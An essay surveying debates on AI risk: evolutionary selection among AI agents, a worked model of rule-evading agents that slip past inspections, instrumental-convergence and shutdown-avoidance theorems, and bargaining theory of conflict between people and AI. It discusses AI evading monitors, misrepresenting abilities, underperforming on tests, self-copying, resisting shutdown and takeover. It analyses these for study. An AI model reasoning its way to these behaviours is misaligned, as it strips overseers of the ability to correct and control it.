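People can control the rules of selection and still get a result that none of them chose. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* with populations of twenty AI agents that did arithmetic. The agents all ran on the same language model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any question.

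Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market a wrong answer cost 500, while in the other wrong answers cost nothing but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable agents. They told neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts how the market worked. In a third set of runs, there was no market, and the researchers removed two agents at random each round.

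| Average of ten runs | Correct answers, round 1 | Correct answers, round 25 | Tokens, round 1 | Tokens, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Language models do sums better when they write out their working, but doing so uses more tokens. Penalising token use favoured prompts that discouraged working, such as "You are a silent calculator", so accuracy fell too. Biologists call such traits correlated, because selection on one also changes the other. The changes in the runs with random removal were not statistically significant, but they may reflect a tendency of the rewriting model to make prompts more elaborate.

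The market that punished mistakes produced accurate agents, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. In the other market, people set the rules, yet the agents became nearly useless. That market was artificial, since few customers would keep paying full price for answers that were wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues expect the problem where buyers can't or don't check the work. Their agents also did not resist anyone or seek power, so the experiment supports only part of Hendrycks's argument. It shows that selection can produce an unwanted trait that neither people nor the agents intended.

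### The exchange over breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. The paper distinguishes two scenarios for selection among AI systems. In the breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls.

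A small ecosystem of this kind has existed since about 1990 in Tierra, a simulation in which short programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites soon appeared, programs that had lost their own copying instructions and used their neighbours'. Tierra's programs cannot survive outside the simulation, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think AI research is moving closer to an ecosystem. They mention the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code and the better versions produce further versions. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay on their article, Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because people chose the coding tests that determine which versions succeed.

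The biologists' main objection to the comparison with domestic animals is that farmers bred cows for milk, and giving more milk does not help a cow escape. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might help them escape. Boudry answers that programmers have made chess computers stronger for decades without making them harder to control. He is right that greater ability does not create a wish to escape. But a chess computer can only choose moves on a board, so the ease of controlling it is weak evidence about agents that can write software and spend money.

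Müller and his co-authors also point out that nobody controls AI breeding centrally. Anyone can modify a model whose developer has published its parameters, and some users will want systems that evade filters or attack computers. Boudry compares this to thousands of medieval farmers breeding crops without a central plan. He argues that so many different breeders are unlikely to converge on one selfish type, and that harm from a malicious breeder comes from human intentions, not blind evolution. He is right about the cause of the harm, but that does not reduce it.

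The three researchers' strongest warning appears in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. They warn that any imperfect control of reproduction will select for traits that enable escape, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria, and conclude that human control must be "absolute and complete". A simple calculation shows that this warning is partly right but goes too far.

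### How evasion spreads

Suppose a company runs a large population of AI agents and regularly replaces them all with copies. One percent of the agents have a trait that lets them evade the company's rules. Evading the rules makes them slightly more profitable, so they leave 1.1 copies for every copy the others leave.

There is at first one evader for every 99 other agents, and this ratio grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. The evaders make up half the population when 1.1ⁿ = 99, where n is the number of generations:

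n = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48

This takes 24 years if a generation is a new model every six months, but about seven weeks if the company revises its agents every night.

Now suppose the company inspects the agents before copying them and removes a fraction d of the evaders. Each evader then leaves 1.1 × (1 − d) copies on average. This is less than 1 if d is greater than 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%. If the company catches one in ten evaders each generation, the trait slowly disappears, so the company doesn't need anything close to absolute control.

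A problem arises when some evaders are harder to catch than others. Suppose the inspection removes 20% of the obvious evaders in each generation but only 2% of a hidden kind, which at first makes up one evader in a hundred. Each obvious evader now leaves an average of 0.88 copies, while each hidden one leaves 1.078.

| Generation | Obvious evaders | Hidden evaders | All evaders |
|---|---|---|---|
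| 0 | 0.99% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 50 | 0.002% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 100 | Almost none | 16% | 16% |
| 123 | Almost none | 51% | 51% |

The company needs to catch more than 9% of each kind of evader, but its inspection misses one kind. The high average catch rate hides this. At the start, the inspection catches almost 20% of all evaders, about twice what seemed to be enough, and for 25 generations it appears to work because the number of evaders falls by nearly nine-tenths. The inspection did not create the hidden evaders, but it left them to multiply while removing the others.

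The calculation also weakens one of Boudry and Friederich's arguments. They consider it almost circular to say that an AI would hide its selfishness during selection, because it would already have to be selfish to do so. In the example, some agents happen to have a form of the trait that the inspection does not detect, but no agent hides anything on purpose.

Yet the result depends on assumptions that may not hold: evasion is advantageous, hidden evaders exist, and the company keeps using the same inspection for a hundred generations. Boudry points out that AI companies retrain their models when they discover bad behaviour. If the company introduced a new test at generation 50 that caught 15% of the hidden evaders, those evaders would decline as well, until a third kind appeared that both tests missed.

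Boudry thinks AI systems will probably go feral at some point, and he expects an arms race like this if they do. He does not expect it to end in disaster. Defenders have kept up with computer viruses for decades, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The exceptions are mostly hosts with no previous exposure to the parasite, like the Hawaiian birds that died of malaria. Ben Scheele and colleagues reported in 2019 that a fungal disease, spread partly by trade in animals, had probably wiped out 90 species of amphibian. Feral AI would also be new to people, but they could see it coming and prepare.

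### Precaution and thresholds

Boudry sent PNAS a shorter version of his case, "Domesticated, not feral". He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but argued that it was further off than the original article suggested. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that breeders of complex AI can test only its outward behaviour and may therefore miss rare catastrophic failures. Simple arithmetic supports this point, since a trial of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong with a system that fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks. The reply also cited reports that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation.

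Müller and colleagues argued that because the possible harm includes the collapse of society, governments should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objected that such precaution can also do harm. In 2021, for example, several countries suspended a COVID vaccine for fear of blood clots, although the disease caused far more of them. Taken literally, a rule that considers only the worst outcome could justify almost any measure, so governments also have to ask what harm each measure would do. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would do little harm, because few legitimate users need such agents, and Boudry supports it. He and his critics therefore disagree more about how near the danger is than about what to do first.

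Neither side had said how a regulator could tell when an AI system was becoming able to evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, proposed checking five things:

- whether the system can start new copies of itself
- whether its instructions, memories or tools persist from one version to the next
- what could change them, such as rewriting or further training
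- what makes some versions spread, such as profit, popularity or success at evading checks
- what the system can reach, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots

The first four largely restate Lewontin's conditions as items for an inspector to check. Rana and Singh would also make developers of powerful agents keep records of descent, like a breeder's pedigrees, and prevent agents from renting computers by themselves. These rules are sensible, but most are prohibitions and procedures rather than measured thresholds. To set a threshold like the 9% in the example, a regulator would have to measure how fast each variant spreads and how often inspections catch it, and the catch rate is hard to estimate for variants that nobody has caught.

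### Behaviour that changes without copying

All of these proposals aim to control the copying of AI systems. But agents that already exist can also change their behaviour. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Zonghao Ying and colleagues, in which AI agents rewrote their own instructions as they bid for contracts. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. Each agent changed individually, without any selection among them. Hendrycks adds that AI systems could pick up selfish behaviour by imitating earlier ones.

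The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematical description of evolution, separates this kind of change from selection:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

- z is a trait, here 1 for an agent that cheats and 0 for one that doesn't, so its average, z̄, is the share of cheats. Δz̄ is the change in that share.
- w is the number of successors an agent leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. An agent that simply carries on counts as its own single successor.
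- Cov(w, z) is the covariance between the two, which is positive if cheats leave more successors than others.
- E(w Δz) is the average change in the trait between an agent and its successors, weighted by the number of successors.

In the evader example, all the change comes from the first term, because evaders leave more copies and every copy is faithful. In a population of 100 agents, five of which cheat, the first term is zero if nobody copies or removes any agent, because each has exactly one successor. If 20 honest agents then imitate the cheats, the share of cheats rises from 5% to 25%, entirely through the second term.

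A company with perfect control over its agents' reproduction could therefore still lose control of their behaviour. Even if it deleted every cheat it found, a cheat that had already influenced two teammates would leave the company worse off than before. To stop the spread, the company would have to limit what agents see of each other's work, much as hospitals isolate infectious patients.

Whether this counts as natural selection depends on what is evolving. Biologists generally assume that selection requires reproduction, but *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that selection can occur without it. One could also treat the cheating habit itself as what reproduces, as some researchers do with songs and rumours. On either view, faithful imitation spreads only habits that some agent already has, whereas blind selection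 can also build new abilities from many small changes.

### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

Evolutionary theory also explains how former competitors can merge. More than a billion years ago, one microbe began living inside another, and its descendants became the mitochondria that supply energy to the cells of animals and plants. Biologists call this a major transition because two organisms that had reproduced separately became parts of one that reproduces as a whole.

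In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that people and AI could become one as they come to depend on each other. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology calls the idea speculative in *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, a statement on the article. Rainey writes in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) that dependence would not be enough unless variation, heredity and reproduction all operated on the combination of human and AI. In an earlier paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, he describes how this might work. Each person would have a personal AI device, and the contents of parents' devices would be copied to their children's.

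Under this arrangement, an AI could leave successors only if its owner had children. A variant that harmed its owner would tend to disappear along with the family, while one that kept its owner healthy would spread. Hendrycks's reasoning still applies, but selection now favours AI that helps people, because neither can reproduce without the other.

Today's AI does not meet this condition, because companies replace a model for millions of users at once and children do not inherit their parents' chatbots. Selection over human generations would also be slow. A helpful variant with the same 10% advantage as the evaders would need more than a thousand years to spread from 1% of families to half of them, while a company can change its software overnight.

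A merger would not necessarily leave people in charge, either. Mitochondria have lost most of their genes and cannot live alone, and the theory does not determine which partner would end up in that position. Some conflict can also continue after a merger. Most plants pass on their mitochondria only through seeds, so pollen is of no use to the mitochondria, and in some species mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making it.

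## Power as a means to almost any goal

Natural selection among AI systems could produce machines that seek power. A single machine could also seek power because it works out that power would help with its task. Most researchers who fear an AI takeover rely on this second argument, which applies even without rivals or inherited drives.

### A badly stated purpose and an intelligence explosion

Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), published an early version of this argument in *Science* in 1960, a year before *African Genesis* appeared. He drew his evidence from games, including a draughts program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM that learned from experience until it could beat Samuel. Wiener concluded that machines can surpass their designers in some respects and may act too fast for anyone to intervene. People therefore had to be sure that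 "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a computer that had learned strategy from war games and won a real war on points, even though the nation did not survive. The computer causes this disaster by following wrong instructions, not by pursuing aims of its own.

In 1965, I. J. Good gave a reason to expect machines to become extremely capable. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities would also be better at designing machines. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

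Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points to a measure of ability. If each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 20 points. If each adds 10% more than the one before, the gain passes 1,000 points after 26 redesigns. Good's reasoning does not settle which pattern is more likely. *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), an AI Frontiers essay by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, argues that a machine might also decline to build its successor because it could not be sure that a more powerful machine would share its goals, the same worry people have about AI.

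### From harmless goals to harmful means

Neither Wiener nor Good explained why a machine with an ordinary purpose would resist its owners or gather resources. Omohundro (2007) tried to in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that unless its designers take special care, a robot built to play chess will resist being turned off and break into other computers to copy itself, because it can't win games while it is off. He started from the economists' model of a rational agent, which gives every outcome a value and picks the action with the highest expected value, the average of the possible outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities.

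Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom thought the word misleading, since it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Most people file their tax returns because it keeps them out of trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Bostrom's own term was instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful. He listed five such means: staying in existence, keeping the same final goal, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources. With the step to human loss added, the argument runs like this:

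1. An AI agent has a final goal and chooses whatever it expects to serve that goal best.
2. For almost any goal, the agent is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, keeps its goal and has more ability and resources.
3. Agents with almost any goal will therefore pursue these things.
4. People are in the way. They can switch the agent off or change its goal, and they use land, energy and materials that it could use.
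5. The agent is capable enough to overcome their resistance.
6. People therefore lose control of the future, and perhaps their lives.

Bostrom argued that even a modest goal might not stop an AI from gathering resources. An AI told to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had made 32, if it had no better use for them. An AI that cared only about one small region could still collect materials from elsewhere to defend it. But he added that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to do it easily, or for one whose equals already own everything within reach.

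### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; final version 2021).

Suppose a machine can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. We do not know its goal, so we draw a reward for each of the four outcomes at random, independently and from the same distribution. Ignoring ties, each outcome has a one in four chance of having the highest reward, so on average shutting down is best in one draw out of four and staying on is best in three. If staying on let the machine choose among 99 outcomes, it would be best in 99 draws out of 100. Staying on is best more often because it leads to more outcomes, and this result does not assume that the machine fears being off.

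Turner and colleagues counted arrangements of rewards instead of drawing rewards at random. Any four different rewards, say 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of these, so staying on is best in the other 18. The theorem generalises this count. Under certain conditions, for any set of rewards, the action that keeps more options open is better than the alternative in at least as many arrangements as it is worse.

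They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it with this formula:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- s is the state the agent is in, and R(s) is the reward for being there. The formula subtracts it because the agent can no longer change it.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later.
- V*(s, γ) is the largest total reward the agent can collect from s onwards, with later rewards discounted by γ.
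- E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have.
- The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

If rewards in the small case are drawn uniformly from 0 to 100, being off has a power of 50, the average of one draw. Being on, with the choice still open, has a power of 75, the average of the best of three draws.

The results rest on several assumptions:

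- The world has a finite number of states. The agent knows which one it is in, and what happens next depends only on that state and its action.
- The agent acts optimally, so it never misses a chance of more reward.
- The larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, in the sense that relabelling the states would fit the smaller set inside it.
- For the result about shutdown, the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future, and "off" is a state it can never leave.

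Turner and colleagues illustrated the shutdown result with the video game *Pac-Man*. Most reward functions have nothing to do with the game's score, but most still make it optimal to avoid the ghosts, because a dead player can reach only the "game over" screen. The theorem does not extend to a takeover. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and wrote that they did not yet understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

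### Useful things that an agent may not pursue

In defining instrumental convergence, Bostrom takes the usefulness of a goal to imply that agents are likely to pursue it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. He writes that a billion dollars would help him reach his goals, but he won't try to become a billionaire because he values his time more and would probably fail. Likewise, an AI whose only goal is to bring you milk as soon as possible has no reason to improve its own mind first. Whether an agent pursues something depends on the drawbacks of pursuing it and on what else the agent could do.

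Gallow then grants his opponents the assumption that an AI's desires are random, and works out what it would do. In a single decision between two options, it is equally likely to prefer either. The three-in-four result concerns a different case, in which an agent that stays on can later choose among three outcomes. Without that later choice, staying on has no advantage. If one of the three outcomes were picked at random, the value of staying on would be the average of three draws, which for a symmetric distribution beats a single draw only half the time.

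He finds three real biases. An agent with random desires tends to favour actions that leave less to chance and actions that allow more choices later. In many cases it also tends to keep its desires as they are, because a changed agent might later choose something the present one does not want. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that rationality requires an agent to keep its desires. Someone who gives up chess for gardening is not irrational for neglecting chess afterwards. Still, an agent that plans ahead will judge a change of goal by the goal it has now.

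An AI can be biased towards having more choices without being biased towards survival. In one of Gallow's examples, an AI can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, after which, if it survives, it faces the same choice again. With random desires, it will probably play, because playing can lead to more choices. Killing everyone might reduce the number of choices an AI faces later, since other people force decisions on it. When readers objected that resources make more plans possible, Gallow replied that such plans also tend to leave more to chance, and that he did not know whether the bias towards more choices or the bias against leaving things to chance would be stronger.

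*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original claim. It describes an agent's power by the set of lotteries the agent can bring about, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. Suppose more money or computing power expands this set so that the agent can make any outcome it wants a little more likely. Then every agent that maximises expected value and prefers some outcomes to others will choose the larger set, and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Survival nearly always expands the set in this way, because an agent that survives can usually get the result its death would have brought by doing nothing.

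Most real choices involve gaining one ability and giving up another, and Tarsney proves that no general ranking by power can predict all such choices. His proof compares two kinds of agent. Suppose there are four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out a single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A second option lets it raise the chance of one outcome to a half, leaving each of the rest at a sixth.

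| Chance of a good outcome | Rule one out | Make one likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes three of the four outcomes | 100% | 83% |
| Agent that likes only one of the four | 33% | 50% |

The agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad result, while the agent that is hard to please wants to reach the one good result. Unless we know which kind we face, we can't say which option gives more power in a sense that predicts the agent's choice. Sharadin raises a related difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal, and Sharadin examines whether the existing accounts can support those arguments.

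So agents will often pursue useful things when doing so barely hinders their goals, and will often forgo them when it would hinder those goals a lot. This is weaker than Bostrom's claim, but it still makes power-seeking a reasonable concern wherever an AI could gain power without much hindering its goal.

### Trained goals and random draws

Developers train an AI and check the results rather than picking its goal at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and Turner argued in 2022 that reward shapes a system's behaviour during training without necessarily becoming the system's goal.

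Training can greatly change the odds that staying on is best. Suppose it reliably gives shutdown a reward of 90 on the scale from 0 to 100 and leaves the other three outcomes random. Staying on is then best only if at least one of the three scores above 90, which happens 27% of the time. If staying on leads to 50 outcomes instead of three, this happens over 99% of the time. The result therefore depends largely on whether training on some outcomes teaches the agent anything about the rest.

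The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, expects a capable AI with reasonable training to generalise from it as he did from his upbringing. He values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disapproves of robbing her. If his values were shuffled among helping, robbing, blackmail and murder, most of the arrangements would favour a crime. But adding crimes to the list does not make him more likely to commit one, because his upbringing did not give each act a separate random value.

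He also shows that the result depends heavily on how one counts outcomes. If engineers replaced the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave, then by the theorem's reasoning most agents would go there and stay. In the small case, with five such states against three, the agent would choose Dreamland in five draws out of eight. If that is right, the danger is easy to remove. A defender may answer that any sensible agent would see counting sheep in one state as much like counting them in another. But then the number of states no longer predicts what an agent will do, so it can't support the shutdown result either.

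Thorstad's criticism succeeds against anyone who treats the theorem as a forecast, but it leaves room for a more limited claim about situations that training did not cover. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár still assumed that an agent's goal is drawn at random, but only from the goals consistent with its training rewards. They proved, under further simplifying assumptions, that the agent would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Thorstad replies that broad training narrows the set of goals consistent with it, and that the known cases of goals going wrong mostly involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that should have opened chests but learned to collect keys. He points out that any current language model can explain why collecting the keys is a mistake. That is evidence that the models understand what people want, but under the orthogonality thesis, understanding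 this does not guarantee acting on it.

The AI Frontiers essay bases the same case on language models in general. The classical arguments treated an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, most of them bad for people. Language models learn by imitating human writing, so their goals should roughly resemble human ones, and Salib and Goldstein find it hard to imagine one using up the world's resources to count paperclips. But they add that developers now also train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers in fields like mathematics, where a computer can check them. This resembles the training of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games and found moves people considered alien. The more an AI's abilities come from this kind of training, the less reassuring it is that the AI first learned from human writing.

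Boudry, in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, returns to his comparison with domestic animals and argues that people project animal instincts onto machines. On this view, engineered goals are narrow and specific to a context. Stuart Russell has pointed out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. But a robot whose goal is only to fetch one cup in one kitchen within the next five minutes has little use for money or a second body, and it may lose nothing its goal covers if someone cancels the order.

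Narrow goals weaken the second premise, because power takes time to acquire and may not become useful before the deadline. But engineers still have to state the limits correctly, which is the problem Wiener raised. A robot fetching coffee might still push past other customers if it has no rule about them. Companies also have reasons to sell agents with broader goals. If an owner asks an AI to keep a business profitable for ten years, money and continued operation will help it meet that goal throughout.

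### How much power an agent would seek

An agent can want some power without wanting all of it. Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: power would help with many goals, many agents will pursue it, and many will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. For example, he would find more money useful, and he works for a salary, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI that disempowered humanity would have to give very little weight to the harm, or value its goal so highly that no harm could outweigh it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state can seek power without destroying every rival, partly because it may care at least a little about people in other countries.

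These objections are stronger against predictions of extinction than against predictions of a takeover. An AI that cared moderately about people might spare their lives and keep them comfortable while still making every important decision itself. States also face other states that can punish them, while Bostrom was mainly worried about an AI with no serious rivals.

Tarsney thinks power-seeking is easiest to predict when an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of the kind he studies could do better by its own standards. Nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive, and an AI with a good chance of getting it would be tempted unless failure would be very bad or its prospects were already excellent. In a world of many powerful parties, where nobody can hope for total control and trying is dangerous, the argument supports much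 weaker predictions.

Giving one party more power also need not leave another with less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who will each accept any topping another suggests. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, and they lose it only when they want different toppings and stop deferring to one another. The fourth premise therefore requires a real conflict between what the AI wants and what people want, and the usefulness of power does not create one.

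Turner and colleagues recount that Marvin Minsky imagined an AI that turned the planet and everyone on it into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The AI comes into conflict with people because its only goal is the proof, and people lose because it can rebuild the Earth.

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) puts the whole chain together. His starting point is that capable agents that plan strategically will, by default, have reasons to gain and keep power. In 2021 he estimated how likely each step was by 2070, assuming the steps before it:

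| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build powerful AI agents | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has lost all power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

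These multiply to about 5%, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Thorstad's criticisms mainly concern power-seeking and the difficulty of alignment. Halving both of those estimates would give a little over 1%. The figures are personal judgements, but they let two people identify where they disagree.

### The argument without its animals

Biology appears in this literature only in passing. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva attaches itself to a rock for life and digests part of its own brain. He uses it to illustrate an exception, since an agent that no longer needs intelligence may do better without it. Turner and colleagues compare their results to convergent evolution, in which traits such as flight arise separately in different species. Removing both examples and Omohundro's word "drives" would leave all six premises unchanged, so the argument does not depend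 on biology. The objection that machines lack a survival instinct therefore does not refute it, because a machine without one could still have a task that it can't finish while it is off.

The argument does borrow from another mid-century science. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the model of an agent that maximises expected value its modern form in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in the 1940s. Economists and psychologists have since found many ways people depart from it. Some AI researchers reply that a sufficiently capable agent would come to fit the model, because an agent that did not would be open to exploitation. For example, an agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap, could lose three pence over three swaps and end up with the drink it started with.

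Tarsney uses the model but is sceptical of this defence of it, and Bostrom notes that an agent loses little by being inconsistent if it never meets a bookmaker who can exploit this. The first premise should therefore be weakened to say only that AI agents will plan fairly consistently towards their goals. The proofs then no longer apply exactly, but the informal reasoning still holds, because even a somewhat inconsistent planner can see that it must keep running to finish its work.

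### Whether the single agent is an animal in disguise

The picture of the agent itself may also be borrowed from biology. An animal has one body and dies once, and the shutdown theorem treats a machine similarly, since "off" is a state it can never leave. But operators can stop a program on Friday and restart it on Monday. If the same three outcomes are still available after the restart, shutting down rules out none of them, and the three-in-four advantage of staying on disappears. An agent that reasoned this way would have little reason to resist a pause. It might still resist deletion, or retraining that changed its goal, and operators often stop a misbehaving system because they want to retrain it.

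Bostrom recognized part of this in 2012. Software agents could copy themselves, exchange memories and rewrite their personalities, so a population of them might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. He suggested telling such agents apart by their final goals instead of their bodies. A copy could then accept its own deletion if others kept pursuing the same goal. This account no longer assumes that an agent has a single body, as an animal does, but it still assumes that the agent has a unified purpose.

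The parts of an animal mostly work together because they can usually reproduce only together. The parts of an AI system have no such history, so they may not all serve one goal. But economists have long modeled firms and governments as single agents, and these lack that history too. A company still tries to avoid bankruptcy even though its departments often disagree.

In AI, the unity can come from how developers build a product. In the usual design for an agent built on a language model, as Tarsney describes it, a user states an objective, the model draws up a plan, and other software carries out the plan and revises it as results come in. The objective may unify the system even if the model has no lasting goals of its own, though perhaps only until the job is done. The argument barely applies to an agent that books a flight and stops, but its premises fit much better when an agent runs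 a company's computers for years, with permission to spend money and start copies of itself.

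## Why rational parties might still fight

An AI agent that runs a company's computers for years could come to want money, electricity or control that its owners also want. People often have such conflicts and usually settle them, because fighting harms both sides. Political scientists have studied why settlements sometimes fail, and several scenarios of conflict between people and AI draw on their theory.

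### Fearon's puzzle

The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders still go to war. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would do better to agree on a settlement in advance.

Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each side 0.1. Fighting is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each side between 0.4 and 0.6. More generally, if country A wins with probability p and the war costs the two sides c_A and c_B, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − c_A and p + c_B.

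The width of this range is the total cost of the war, so there is always room for a deal. Greater strength changes the terms but does not by itself create a reason to fight. A country with an 80% chance of winning would refuse anything below 0.7, and its rival would concede up to 0.9 to avoid fighting. In the mid-century stories, by contrast, superiority was enough to explain conquest.

Fearon assumes that the prize can be divided and that neither side likes gambling, so each would prefer half the territory to an even chance of all or nothing. He accepts that irrational leaders, and leaders who leave their soldiers to bear the suffering, also cause wars. He finds two main reasons why a deal between rational parties might fail.

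One reason rational parties might still fight is private information. If both countries in the example are certain of winning, each expects 0.9 from a war, and no division can satisfy both. Talking may not help, because a weak country would also claim to be strong. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan knew more about both armies, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could not reveal its plan of attack without spoiling it.

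In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Simon Goldstein expects this problem to be worse between people and AI. Multiple-choice test scores can't be converted into odds of winning a war, and there are no past wars between people and machines to learn from. But developers can test copies of an AI system thousands of times, while generals can't test an enemy army this way. This testing should narrow the disagreement, unless the system recognises the tests and deliberately underperforms.

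### Promises that cannot survive a shift in power

The other reason is that one side may be unable to keep its promises. Suppose two countries share an income of 1 every year for ten years. A war costs each of them 1, and the winner takes all the income from then on. One country is growing stronger, and its chance of winning is 50% this year and 90% from next year.

For the declining country, fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. Fighting next year would be worth 0.1 × 9 − 1 = −0.1, so the declining country would then accept any terms, and the rising country could take everything. The most the rising country can credibly offer for peace is all of this year's income.

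| Declining country's choice | This year | Next nine years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for ten years | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| War now (expected value) | | | 4 |
| Best offer the rising country would honour | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A rising country and a declining one would both do better with equal shares than with war, and both know it. But nothing would make the rising country keep sharing once it was strong, so the declining country fights. Even if it expects no attack, it fears, as Fearon puts it, the peace it will have to accept later. He thinks this kind of fear about Russia's growing army made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, though it probably did not cause the war on its own.

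The size of the shift matters. If the rising country's chance grew only to 55%, its rival could still insist on a decent share later, so waiting could give the rival as much as 4.05, slightly more than war would. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, likewise finds that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down. Goldstein expects AI to produce such shifts, because new models sometimes gain abilities suddenly and may help to build their successors. He recommends capping increases in capability.

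Some bargains would shift power between the parties. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Goldstein sees the same problem with an AI off switch, since an AI that accepted one would be weaker in every later dispute. People who let an AI improve itself would likewise weaken their own position.

### Contracts between people and AI

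Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib have proposed a legal remedy. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider misaligned AI systems of roughly human ability. Under present law such a system is property. Its owner has a reason to delete or retrain it, since a system that shared more of the owner's goals would be worth more. The AI has a reason to resist, and to act against anyone who would help the owner. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the choice with these payoffs:

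| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AI each get more by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, though both could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

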